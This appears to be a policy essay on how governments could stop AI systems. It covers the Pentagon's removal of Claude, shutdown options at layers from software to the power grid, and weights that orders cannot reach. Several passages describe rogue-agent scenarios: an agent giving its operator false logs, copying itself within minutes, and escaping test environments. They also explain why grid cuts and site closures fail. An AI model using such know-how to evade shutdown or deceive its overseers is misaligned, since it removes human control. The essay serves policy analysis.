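The US government had already struggled with its dependence on Anthropic. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and it refused.

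In a post on 27 February, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. In the same post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he gave agencies like the Defense Department six months to phase it out. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That deadline passed on 2 September.

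In June, the department was still looking for a replacement and was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems, including Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence. *미 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report from 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The article puts the delay at about two months, although 5 October was only five weeks after the end of August.

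Meanwhile, Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's directive and one of the two supply chain designations.
- On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against military decisions during an active conflict, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.
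- On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked the measures before her. She still left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
- On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law on procurement security.

None of these rulings obliged the department to keep Claude, so they can't explain why removing it took so long.

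Anthropic argued that the department should have considered less intrusive measures. In the September ruling, the majority replied that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's uses of Claude. To write a narrow order, the department would first have had to find out where Claude was used and for what. A total ban let it decide without that information, but staff still had to find every use of Claude before they could remove it.

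In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had written the law for sabotage and deception, and that it did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between agreeing to the government's demands and risking being labeled a security threat. That supplier may therefore accept terms it considers unsafe.

The department also feared that Anthropic might use its own power over Claude. After an Anthropic executive questioned how a contractor had used Claude in an operation abroad, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, doubted whether the company could be trusted to keep its software working. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote kill switch. The court answered that the company shaped Claude's behaviour when it trained each new version, and that the department couldn't use AI "trapped in amber". On this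 view, a military that needs regular updates depends on its supplier even if the supplier cannot switch off the copy the military already has.

### Unable or unwilling

An authority is unable to stop a system if no available act, whatever its consequences, would stop it by the deadline. It is unwilling if an available act would stop the system in time but the authority won't accept the consequences. The system keeps running in both cases, so an outsider can easily confuse the two.

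In March, the Defense Department was probably unwilling to disconnect Claude. It controlled its own systems and could give orders to its contractors, so its staff could presumably have cut Claude's connections within days, but the department would have lost an intelligence tool during a war. It would almost certainly have accepted that loss if someone had discovered that Claude was sending secrets to an enemy.

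By the end of August, the department was closer to being unable to remove Claude. It wanted to keep the surrounding systems working, and apparently couldn't do both by the date it had set. It could still have removed Claude if it had given up on keeping those systems working. Whether an authority counts as unable to remove an AI system therefore depends on what else it insists on keeping.

Slow compliance may also mean officials don't think the danger is very great. Lin noted that the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after acting against it. The administration was still divided in September, when a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). But the appeals court found ample support for the department's view that Claude posed a risk.

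An authority that is unable to stop a system needs better technical controls, or an order that fits the existing ones, while one that is unwilling needs a way to make stopping less disruptive. A faster off switch for Claude would not have helped the Defense Department in March, because the department had no replacement ready.

### What would make narrower orders possible

Identity checks help most if providers do them before an emergency. A provider could verify new users when they sign up and require business customers to record which employees use its models. For the June order, it would also have needed proof of immigration status, which most people would be reluctant to give a chatbot company. Providers can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but users can hide their location by routing traffic through another country. Such checks suit orders that allow some mistakes,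 but they could make the services less private and exclude people without the right documents.

A per-capability switch limits one function and leaves the rest of the model running. The classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 works roughly this way. Its precision depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of them but also 1% of harmless requests. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if another model can answer the harmless requests, but it would be a serious problem for a security team that needs help during an attack.

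Developers could prepare several settings for such a filter in advance, so that an authority could order a stricter one without waiting for new training. A shared scale for the severity of bypasses would help the authority choose a setting. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's account of the June bypass is accurate, that bypass would score low on at least the first two. An authority would want its own staff to do the scoring, since the companies drafting the scale develop or sell the models.

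Tiered access gives different groups different versions of a model, so an authority can suspend the most capable tier without affecting the public one. Anthropic has continued this arrangement since the June order. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Tiered access disadvantages everyone outside the top tier, which may include small security firms and foreign hospitals that need the best defensive tools as much as large American companies do. And if the tiers share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, a bypass in the public version can undermine the separation.

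Maldonado wants governments to apply such measures in stages, starting with a private warning and time to fix the fault. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act also includes graduated measures. A staged approach would need an exception for emergencies, because an attack in progress might do most of its damage before the warning period ended.

Fallback systems reduce the disruption a stop causes, if users have tested them. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their data rules, promises to customers and validation procedures before moving work to another model. An organisation that waits until the first model is shut off may find that the second gives different answers or lacks permission to handle medical records. A hospital could practise by switching off its main model for one quiet hour each month and recording which tasks fail.

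The fallback should also come from a different supplier. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, customers could move to Opus 4.8 because the order named only two models. Opus 4.8 would not have helped the Defense Department, which had excluded all of Anthropic's products. Two suppliers may still rent computers from the same cloud company, so an order to switch off those computers could disable both the main system and the fallback.

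## Cutting off computers and electricity

The US government got Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because Anthropic switched the model off. If a developer refused, or no longer controlled its system, a government would have to turn to someone else whose equipment the system depends on, such as a cloud company, an internet provider or an electricity utility. Some of them could act within minutes, but the further a company is from the model, the more other services it usually has to shut off along with the model.

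### Where someone can stop a running system

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and one company usually owns both the plant and its emergency system. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe possible shutdown switches for AI at every level from the chips to the software through which the system acts online. These levels often have different owners, and six of them matter most.

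| Layer | Who holds the control | How fast it can work | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The company that offers the app or agent | Seconds to minutes | Other functions or users of the same app |
| Model service | The developer, or whoever hosts the model | Minutes | Every product that relies on that model |
| Cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes | Everything else the customer runs under the account |
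| Network | Internet providers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | Minutes for one address, perhaps days for every route | All other traffic on the blocked connections |
| Data centre | The operator of the building | Minutes for one cabinet of machines, perhaps hours for a whole site | Other tenants' machines, if the whole site closes |
| Power | The utility or grid operator | Seconds to cut the grid connection, but backup power then takes over | Every tenant without working backup, and possibly neighbours |

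The times are rough estimates that assume the owner is willing to act and knows exactly what to stop. If the owner is unwilling, most of the delay comes from the legal process.

The best layer at which to intervene depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the criminal's internet addresses, restricting access to the model's interface, blocking the software that lets the model act as an agent, or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once and more coordination between the owners of the layers involved.

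Colgan and colleagues order the options from monitoring to shutting down the electricity grid, and explain how each can fail. Revoking the system's credentials doesn't work if it has others that nobody knows about. A developer can shut down its own model but not copies on other people's machines. The operator of a data centre may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. The last option before the grid is forcing internet companies to disconnect the system, which requires reaching every one of many private firms. The legal powers for doing that are ill-suited, untested or both.

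Even so, cutting the network has some advantages over cutting the power. A diesel generator can't restore an internet connection. The machines also keep running, so investigators can examine them later, and the operator can reconnect the innocent tenants first. But data centres buy connections from several carriers so that a single broken cable won't take them offline, and an authority would need to find every connection.

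### Why losing one site rarely stops a service

A large provider keeps copies of a model's weights in several regions. Software called a load balancer spreads users' requests among the sites and checks every few seconds whether each site is responding. When one stops responding, the load balancer sends that site's requests to the others. Engineers design services this way to survive fires and storms, and the software reacts the same way when a government closes a site.

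Suppose a service runs at four equal sites, each at 70% of capacity. If one closes, the other three have to run at about 93%, and users may notice nothing. If two close, the remaining two can handle about 71% of the requests. The service becomes slow or turns people away, but it doesn't stop until all four sites are down.

The authority could avoid this by going to the developer, who can shut down every instance from one place. Without the developer's help, it has to shut down every site at roughly the same time. Colgan and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the sites that could run it are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. Physical shutdown therefore works best for a system that runs in one known building.

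### Who else is in the building

Many data centres are colocation sites, where unrelated companies rent space for their own machines. Cloud companies can also run several customers' programs on the same machine.

An agent might need only a tiny part of such a building. If it ran on 64 chips that each drew 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, it would use 96 kilowatts, or about 0.2% of the power of a 50-megawatt site. Cutting the site's electricity to stop that agent would stop about 500 times as much computing as necessary. If the operator switched off only the cabinets running the agent, the other tenants might not notice.

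The other tenants could include a hospital's records system or a bank. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If a utility balances its network with AI that runs in the affected building, a shutdown meant to protect the utility from a rogue agent could harm it instead. To weigh that harm, an authority would need a list of the site's critical tenants, but the operator may not know what its tenants' machines do.

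### The Brown University white paper

In a white paper published on 28 October 2026 by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues examine whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They conclude that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". If private firms don't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, and cutting power is at best a weak fallback.

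That conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable hardware and that its developer can't shut down. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, and in a minor incident, nobody would want to black out a data centre.

In this example, a mid-sized firm builds a hacking agent on a licensed model. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, collects payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

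Nobody wrote electricity law with a rogue AI in mind. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. The rules also date from a time when nothing that happened autonomously inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

The federal government has emergency powers over the grid, but it has recently used them to keep electricity flowing. In May 2025, the Energy Department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to make a Michigan utility halt the planned retirement of a power plant, according to the Michigan Law Review article *The President and the Power Grid*. During a winter storm in January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright allowed two grid operators and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centres to turn on their backup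 generators, Fortune (2026) reported. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six similar authorisations between May and July that year for PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago.

Those orders take data centres off the grid to free up electricity for other customers. The data centres keep computing on their own generators, so the orders would not stop an AI system running there in an emergency.

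In August, the grid operator PJM proposed a procedure for reducing data centres' demand before households lose power, but acknowledged that it had no authority to curtail those sites and would need the states' cooperation, according to a news report relayed by Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more responsibility during shortages, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American. If grid operators can't easily restrict data centres even to prevent a blackout, which is their core job, they are unlikely to have a quick way of doing it for a reason unrelated to electricity.

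The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty about who may act. It criticizes current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. The AI Kill Switch Act is a partial exception, but, as DW notes, it relies on the AI company to disable or throttle its own processes. That would not help with an agent the company doesn't control.

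Draft rules from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, may make it slightly easier to locate an agent. The rules would require the owners and operators of large computing sites to register with NERC. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee, says registration would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts on high-voltage connections. An official who knew which building to look for could then find out whom to call. But the register would not list which models run in each building, and an agent on 64 chips could easily be at a site too small to require registration.

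### What happened when Virginia's data centres left the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running without their grid connection. PJM has recorded three such events in Dominion Energy's Virginia service area, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres.

On 10 July 2024, a transmission line's lightning protection device failed, and the line's voltage dipped several times. Each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, according to the American Public Power Association. The dips caused 60 data centres to switch to backup power, Data Center Dynamics reported. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid. A similar amount left on 17 February 2025.

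The third event, on 22 July 2026, was the largest PJM has experienced. At 7:56 in the morning, a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on a line in northern Virginia, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to do the same. PJM put the total transfer at about 3,800 megawatts, a little less than the sum of the two waves. Demand across PJM's territory fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or 3.8%. In Dominion's area, it fell by 22% in about a minute.

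Operations inside the buildings were almost unaffected. An engineer who designs power systems for data centres explained in Power Magazine that a switch operates within a fraction of a cycle of the alternating current, batteries take over, the generators receive a signal to start, and the site "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The customers returned to grid power within 30 minutes.

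These events are good evidence that a sudden power cut won't stop a data centre, but they don't quite test a shutdown order. No utility disconnected any customers. In 2024, the customers' own protective equipment disconnected them, and NERC's *Incident Review* attributes the lost demand to data centres transferring to their backup systems. In July 2026, the batteries and generators also had to work for only a short time. If a utility kept a site disconnected for a week, the site would need more diesel. The government could then try to stop the fuel deliveries, which would also require legal authority. This might eventually shut the site down, but an agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

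Cutting off many data centres at once would also disturb the grid, because power stations would briefly produce too much electricity and frequency and voltage would rise. In July 2026, the frequency reached 60.092 hertz instead of the normal 60, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. Reliability was not seriously affected, but the data centres in Loudoun County alone can draw up to 4,248 megawatts, so disconnecting all of them at full load would be a bigger shock than the July event. A planned disconnection could disturb the grid less, since the operator could reduce generation at the same time and switch off one site after another, but it would take longer.

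If the backup power eventually failed, such a blackout could also disrupt internet service for people with no connection to the AI system. Dominion says the two clusters in northern Virginia handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. That often repeated figure is probably too high, but even a small fraction of that traffic would involve huge numbers of these people.

Regulators are now trying to keep data centres connected to the grid. On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computing sites by the end of the year. Rules on how large a disturbance these sites must tolerate without disconnecting should follow in 2027. Those rules would make accidental disconnections rarer, but would not give anyone a new right to disconnect a site on purpose or switch off its generators.

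### Sites with no grid connection

Some new data centres may have no grid connection to cut. By October 2026, developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres because connecting to the grid takes so long, according to Cleanview data cited in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026). *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) gives two examples from West Texas: a 7.6-gigawatt site that Amazon is developing and a site of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing with the oil company Chevron.

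Many of these plants will probably never be built, since developers often propose more than they build. If they are built, an order to the local utility would achieve nothing, and the authority would have to address whoever runs the gas plant or supplies the gas. This could be easier in one respect than cutting off power from the grid, because a plant that serves a single data centre can stop without affecting any household. But if the AI company also controls the power plant, the authority would again have to ask the company that had already refused.

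A data centre's operator can turn it off with or without a grid connection, because the operator controls the machines, the batteries and the generators. An authority that has the operator's cooperation therefore doesn't need the utility's help. If the operator won't cooperate, cutting the grid connection mostly just starts the generators. The remaining physical option is to send police and engineers into the building, which needs a judge to approve the warrant and someone who can recognise the right machines.

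In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes chips that work only while they receive a message from the authorities every minute. Backup power would not keep these chips working if the messages stopped. But a fault in the system that sends the messages could stop every such chip within a minute, including those in hospitals, and an attacker could try to cause that fault.

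### If the system is everywhere

No single operator or utility could shut down an AI that had spread to computers around the world. In a preliminary study for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme responses that a state could, in principle, carry out quickly and alone.

- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse comes from a nuclear explosion far above the ground and can damage electronics and power equipment over a very large area. It would hit hospitals and water pumps as well as data centres, and would destroy much of the equipment that people would need to recover. Shielded machines, and those out of range, could survive.
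- A global internet shutdown would do less physical damage but would stop payments, deliveries and most communication. Tens of thousands of separately run networks make up the internet, and no one has a switch for all of them. The people coordinating the shutdown would lose their own connections too.
- Specialised AI could hunt for the rogue system and disrupt it. This might spare most bystanders, but the hunters would have to be able to enter other people's computers and outperform their target, and they could get out of control themselves.

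In September 2026, Vermeer told Hall that stopping a system on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". A government would also be reluctant to use the first two options unless it was nearly certain of the threat, and by then the AI would have had plenty of time to prepare. Better options for a single building are worth much more than a plan for the whole planet, since they might prevent the need for a global shutdown.

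### Whether a case would get that far

Most incidents would probably end before anyone asked a utility to cut the power. A developer that hosts its own model can shut it down and usually wants to. Axios reported that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, and calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable.

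*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of incident. By October 2026, AI systems had already broken into other organisations' computers and out of their own test environments. The other two kinds, full escape and infiltration from the inside, were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. A government would need to cut power from the grid mainly to stop something close to a full escape.

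Even Colgan and colleagues' scenario might end sooner than they fear. The agent runs on machines that a known firm rents in a data centre. If hospitals could convince the firm that its logs were false, the firm could ask the data centre to switch off its cabinets. If the firm refused, the data centre's operator would have little reason to protect a tenant whose machines were attacking hospitals, although it might want legal cover against a claim for breach of contract. Courts can also act quickly if the harm would be immediate and irreparable, in which case a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the same day without first hearing the other side.

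However, someone first has to notice the problem and agree that it is serious. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no consensus on the best warning signs. Detection depends on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Companies' safety frameworks also don't set clear thresholds for escalating an incident, so even a company that is willing to cooperate can spend days deciding whether it needs to act.

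Companies may also be unwilling to shut a system down. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even when one is trivial to build, because stopping a system hurts a company's operations and competitive position. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, argued that companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer". In the Brown scenario, a firm sells the agent's services and would lose its product by admitting the fault.

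Tracing an AI agent to a building may take longer than getting a court order. Suppose investigators need 24 hours to trace the agent, six hours to get an order from a judge and one hour to have the operator carry it out, for a total of 31 hours. A new law that let officials act without a court would cut the total to 25 hours, but halving the tracing time would cut it to 19.

Cutting off computers or electricity would not help against an agent that can quickly copy itself elsewhere. Heatmap News notes that an agent might do this while the authorities were still going through the legal process. If its weights take up one terabyte and it has a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 13 minutes. Colgan and colleagues assume in their scenario that an agent can't re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They accept that a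 shutdown is unlikely to work if it can.

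## Copies that an order cannot reach

An AI agent can be beyond an authority's reach without having copied itself, because people may already have copied its weights. New copies can also appear faster than officials can trace the old ones.

### How quickly a model can spread

A model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights) takes up 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that file in about 13 minutes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model with 128 gigabytes left for processing requests.

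The transfer time assumes that the connection runs at full speed and the disks at both ends keep up. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer takes over two hours, which is still quick compared with a legal process. A model that uses two bytes per parameter takes twice as long to send and needs a second server. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter usually lowers its quality somewhat, but the model then fits on four of the chips.

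A nearly complete recall is much less useful for model weights than for kettles. A manufacturer that gets back 99% of 10,000 faulty kettles leaves 100 in use. If a developer somehow got users to delete 99% of 10,000 copies of a model, 100 would also remain, but the people who kept them could make more. If the number of copies doubled every 13 minutes, there would be more than 10,000 again in about an hour and a half.

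### Who can still receive an order

Copies end up out of reach in three main ways, and each leaves different people for an authority to address.

| What happened | Who can still receive an order | Who is hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published the weights | Download sites, cloud companies and businesses that openly use the model | People with private copies, and hosts abroad |
| Someone stole the weights | Cloud companies the thief uses, and the thief if police can identify and reach them | A hidden thief, or a foreign state |
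| A company abroad hosts the service | App stores, internet providers and local businesses that build on the service | The company itself, if it has no local staff or assets |

An industry letter in favour of open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that developers lose control of the weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

A thief has good reasons to keep stolen weights secret, since a secret copy is worth more and attracts less police attention. There may therefore be only one or two copies at first, but they will be harder to find than a public download. If the thief publishes the weights, the situation becomes much like a deliberate release, but nobody has a licence to use the model, so download sites have a clear reason to remove it.

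If the provider of a service hosted abroad has kept its weights private, there may be no outside copies to worry about, and the provider could stop the service in minutes. But the authority may have no way to make it do so.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek hosts a chatbot in China and also publishes its models' weights. In January 2025, millions of people downloaded the chatbot within days. On 28 January, after a complaint from a consumer organisation, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data the chatbot collected and where it stored them. According to *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, by the lawyer D'Ottavio, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law.

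The authority found this answer "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January, it ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, according to the Italian Data Protection Authority's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reports that the companies could face administrative and criminal sanctions for ignoring the order. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so full compliance would have meant ending the service in Italy.

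The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores before the order, possibly because of the authority's questions. Getting round the removal took some effort, because a VPN, which routes a user's traffic through another country, doesn't change the country of an app store account, as TechRadar's *DeepSeek disappears from the Italian App Store and Google Play Store* explains. But D'Ottavio reports that the website was still reachable on the day of the order, although DeepSeek was restricting new accounts because of cyberattacks. The weights also remained available from sites such as Hugging Face, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

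A year later, DeepSeek was still serving Italians. In January 2026, it settled a separate case with Italy's competition authority, which had accused it of not warning users clearly enough that the chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek agreed to show warnings in Italian to people with Italian internet addresses. A journalist who set the website to Italian found a longer warning already there, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). The Italian Competition Authority (2026) said the new measures covered the websites and apps people use to access the service. Unless the data protection authority had lifted its order by then, the settlement improved a service that was still under orders to stop handling Italians' data.

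DeepSeek at first denied that EU law applied to it, but later negotiated through a London-based law firm and submitted three sets of proposals. It faced a fine of up to €10 million if it broke its promises. The competition authority was demanding much less than that DeepSeek leave the market. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told the newspaper that DeepSeek could change its interface and terms fairly easily, but that technical improvements were harder to guarantee. A foreign provider that wants customers may well obey a modest order but ignore a drastic one.

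The downloadable weights mattered little for Italy's original complaint, which was about personal data going to China. Someone who runs DeepSeek's model on their own computer in Milan sends no data there. If the complaint had been that the model helped people make weapons, the order would have failed, because people could still have used downloaded copies for that purpose.

### App stores in Germany and South Korea

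The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. On 6 May 2025, she asked the company to make its data transfers to China comply with EU law, stop them, or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to her office's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025). She had not fined DeepSeek because she could not have enforced a fine in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*.

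Apple and Google refused to block the app. The commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, says she would file a complaint against the refusal and could then start a dispute settlement procedure. Both companies have offices in the EU and could have removed the app within hours, but the law she used only required them to review her notice and decide whether to act on it. The case therefore shows the limits of a request to an app store, but it is weak evidence of what a binding order would achieve.

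South Korea had more success. On 15 February 2025, DeepSeek's apps became unavailable in the country's app stores while the company worked with officials on privacy, according to PBS News' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). People who already had the app, or who used DeepSeek on a computer, could keep using it. An official said that "due to the nature of the internet, blocking is not easy", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Still, losing only new users was apparently enough to make DeepSeek comply in part. Downloads resumed about two months later, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published it in Korean and accepted some of the government's recommendations, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports.

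### The blocks on Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia went further in January 2026 by blocking the chatbot Grok for existing users too, Indonesia on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already sent formal notices to X and xAI. The safeguards in place relied largely on users reporting images after the fact, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

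When a reporter for the news agency AFP sent Grok prompts from Kuala Lumpur on the first day of the Malaysian block, the chatbot didn't respond. This test doesn't show how many people got around the block, and many could probably have done so with a VPN. But both governments mainly wanted X to change the service, and for that the block only had to put pressure on X.

Malaysia blocked Grok for 12 days and Indonesia for 22. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X gave it "a written commitment containing concrete steps" against misuse, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). The ministry said it could suspend Grok again if it found violations. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), an Indonesian official called X's measures "layered" and said they would be continuously verified.

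The blocks probably weren't the only reason X gave way, because several other governments were criticising or investigating Grok at the same time. It also mattered that X could still change the chatbot for everyone at once. If users had been running the image generator from weights on their own computers, neither government would have had anyone to bargain with.

### The argument for acting before publication

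If orders work badly once copies have spread, it seems natural to give them earlier. Maldonado, whose main concern was the Fable 5 order, argues that the most meaningful point to intervene on open-weight models is before publication. A stronger version of the argument says this is the only useful moment. It has four premises:

1. After publication, nobody can get every copy back.
2. People with a copy can remove its safeguards.
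3. A few copies in the wrong hands are enough to cause the harm.
4. Before publication, an authority can identify the developer, judge the model and stop its release.

The first premise is almost certain for any popular model, and the second is well supported. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, points out that users can bypass built-in safeguards through further training or clever prompts. A developer can fix a weakness in a hosted model for every user. If the model is open-weight, the developer can only publish a better version, and anyone who prefers the weaker safeguards can keep the old one.

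Whether the third premise holds depends on the harm. If a model can help someone cause a pandemic, one surviving copy could be enough. Sexual deepfakes do more damage the more people make them, so removing an image model from popular apps would prevent a lot of harm even if thousands of private copies survived.

The fourth premise is the weakest. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. An authority that learned of the model from the announcement had 11 days to test it and reach a decision. Even then, only the Chinese government was in a strong position to make Moonshot withhold the weights. An American or European rule on publishing weights would bind local developers much more reliably than Chinese ones.

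China might restrict releases for its own reasons. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, while Washington was preparing action against Chinese technology companies. But the draft that China's commerce ministry published in October would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

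American law has also left this gap open. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that put export controls on the weights of certain closed models but excluded published ones. A developer could therefore avoid the controls by publishing the weights, which nobody can undo. The government later rescinded the rule.

An authority that wrongly delays a safe model before publication can allow its release a month later, but it can't take back a dangerous model once the developer has published it. That is a good reason for testing the most capable models before release, but not for blocking them all. Microsoft argues in its letter that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE, and says that the company never advocated a ban. *Beyond the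 Binary* proposes a compromise in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how openly a developer can release each model.

The "only" in the stronger version of the argument still overstates the case. Researchers sometimes discover a model's capabilities months after its release, and an authority then has to use whatever controls are left.

### What an authority can do after publication

Large models still need hardware that few people have at home, such as a server with eight 141-gigabyte chips. A service with millions of users needs many such servers, which are hard to hide, so an authority could probably find and close a popular service built on a banned model. But a criminal group needs only one server, which it can rent under a false name or keep in an office, and officials would struggle to find it unless the chips could report their location. Hardware becomes less of an obstacle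 mainly as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each needs only one 141-gigabyte chip.

Authorities can also act against the companies that supply the model files and the servers. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people would have to get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban could reach. It compares such a ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which are worth having even though some people break them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the similar but more cautious argument that export controls can still work after developers lose control of a model, but only at the right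 chokepoints.

The American government already has legal tools to restrict the use of Chinese AI models. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List in 2025, which would in effect have barred US companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the White House could impose sanctions. Large American companies would almost certainly comply with either measure.

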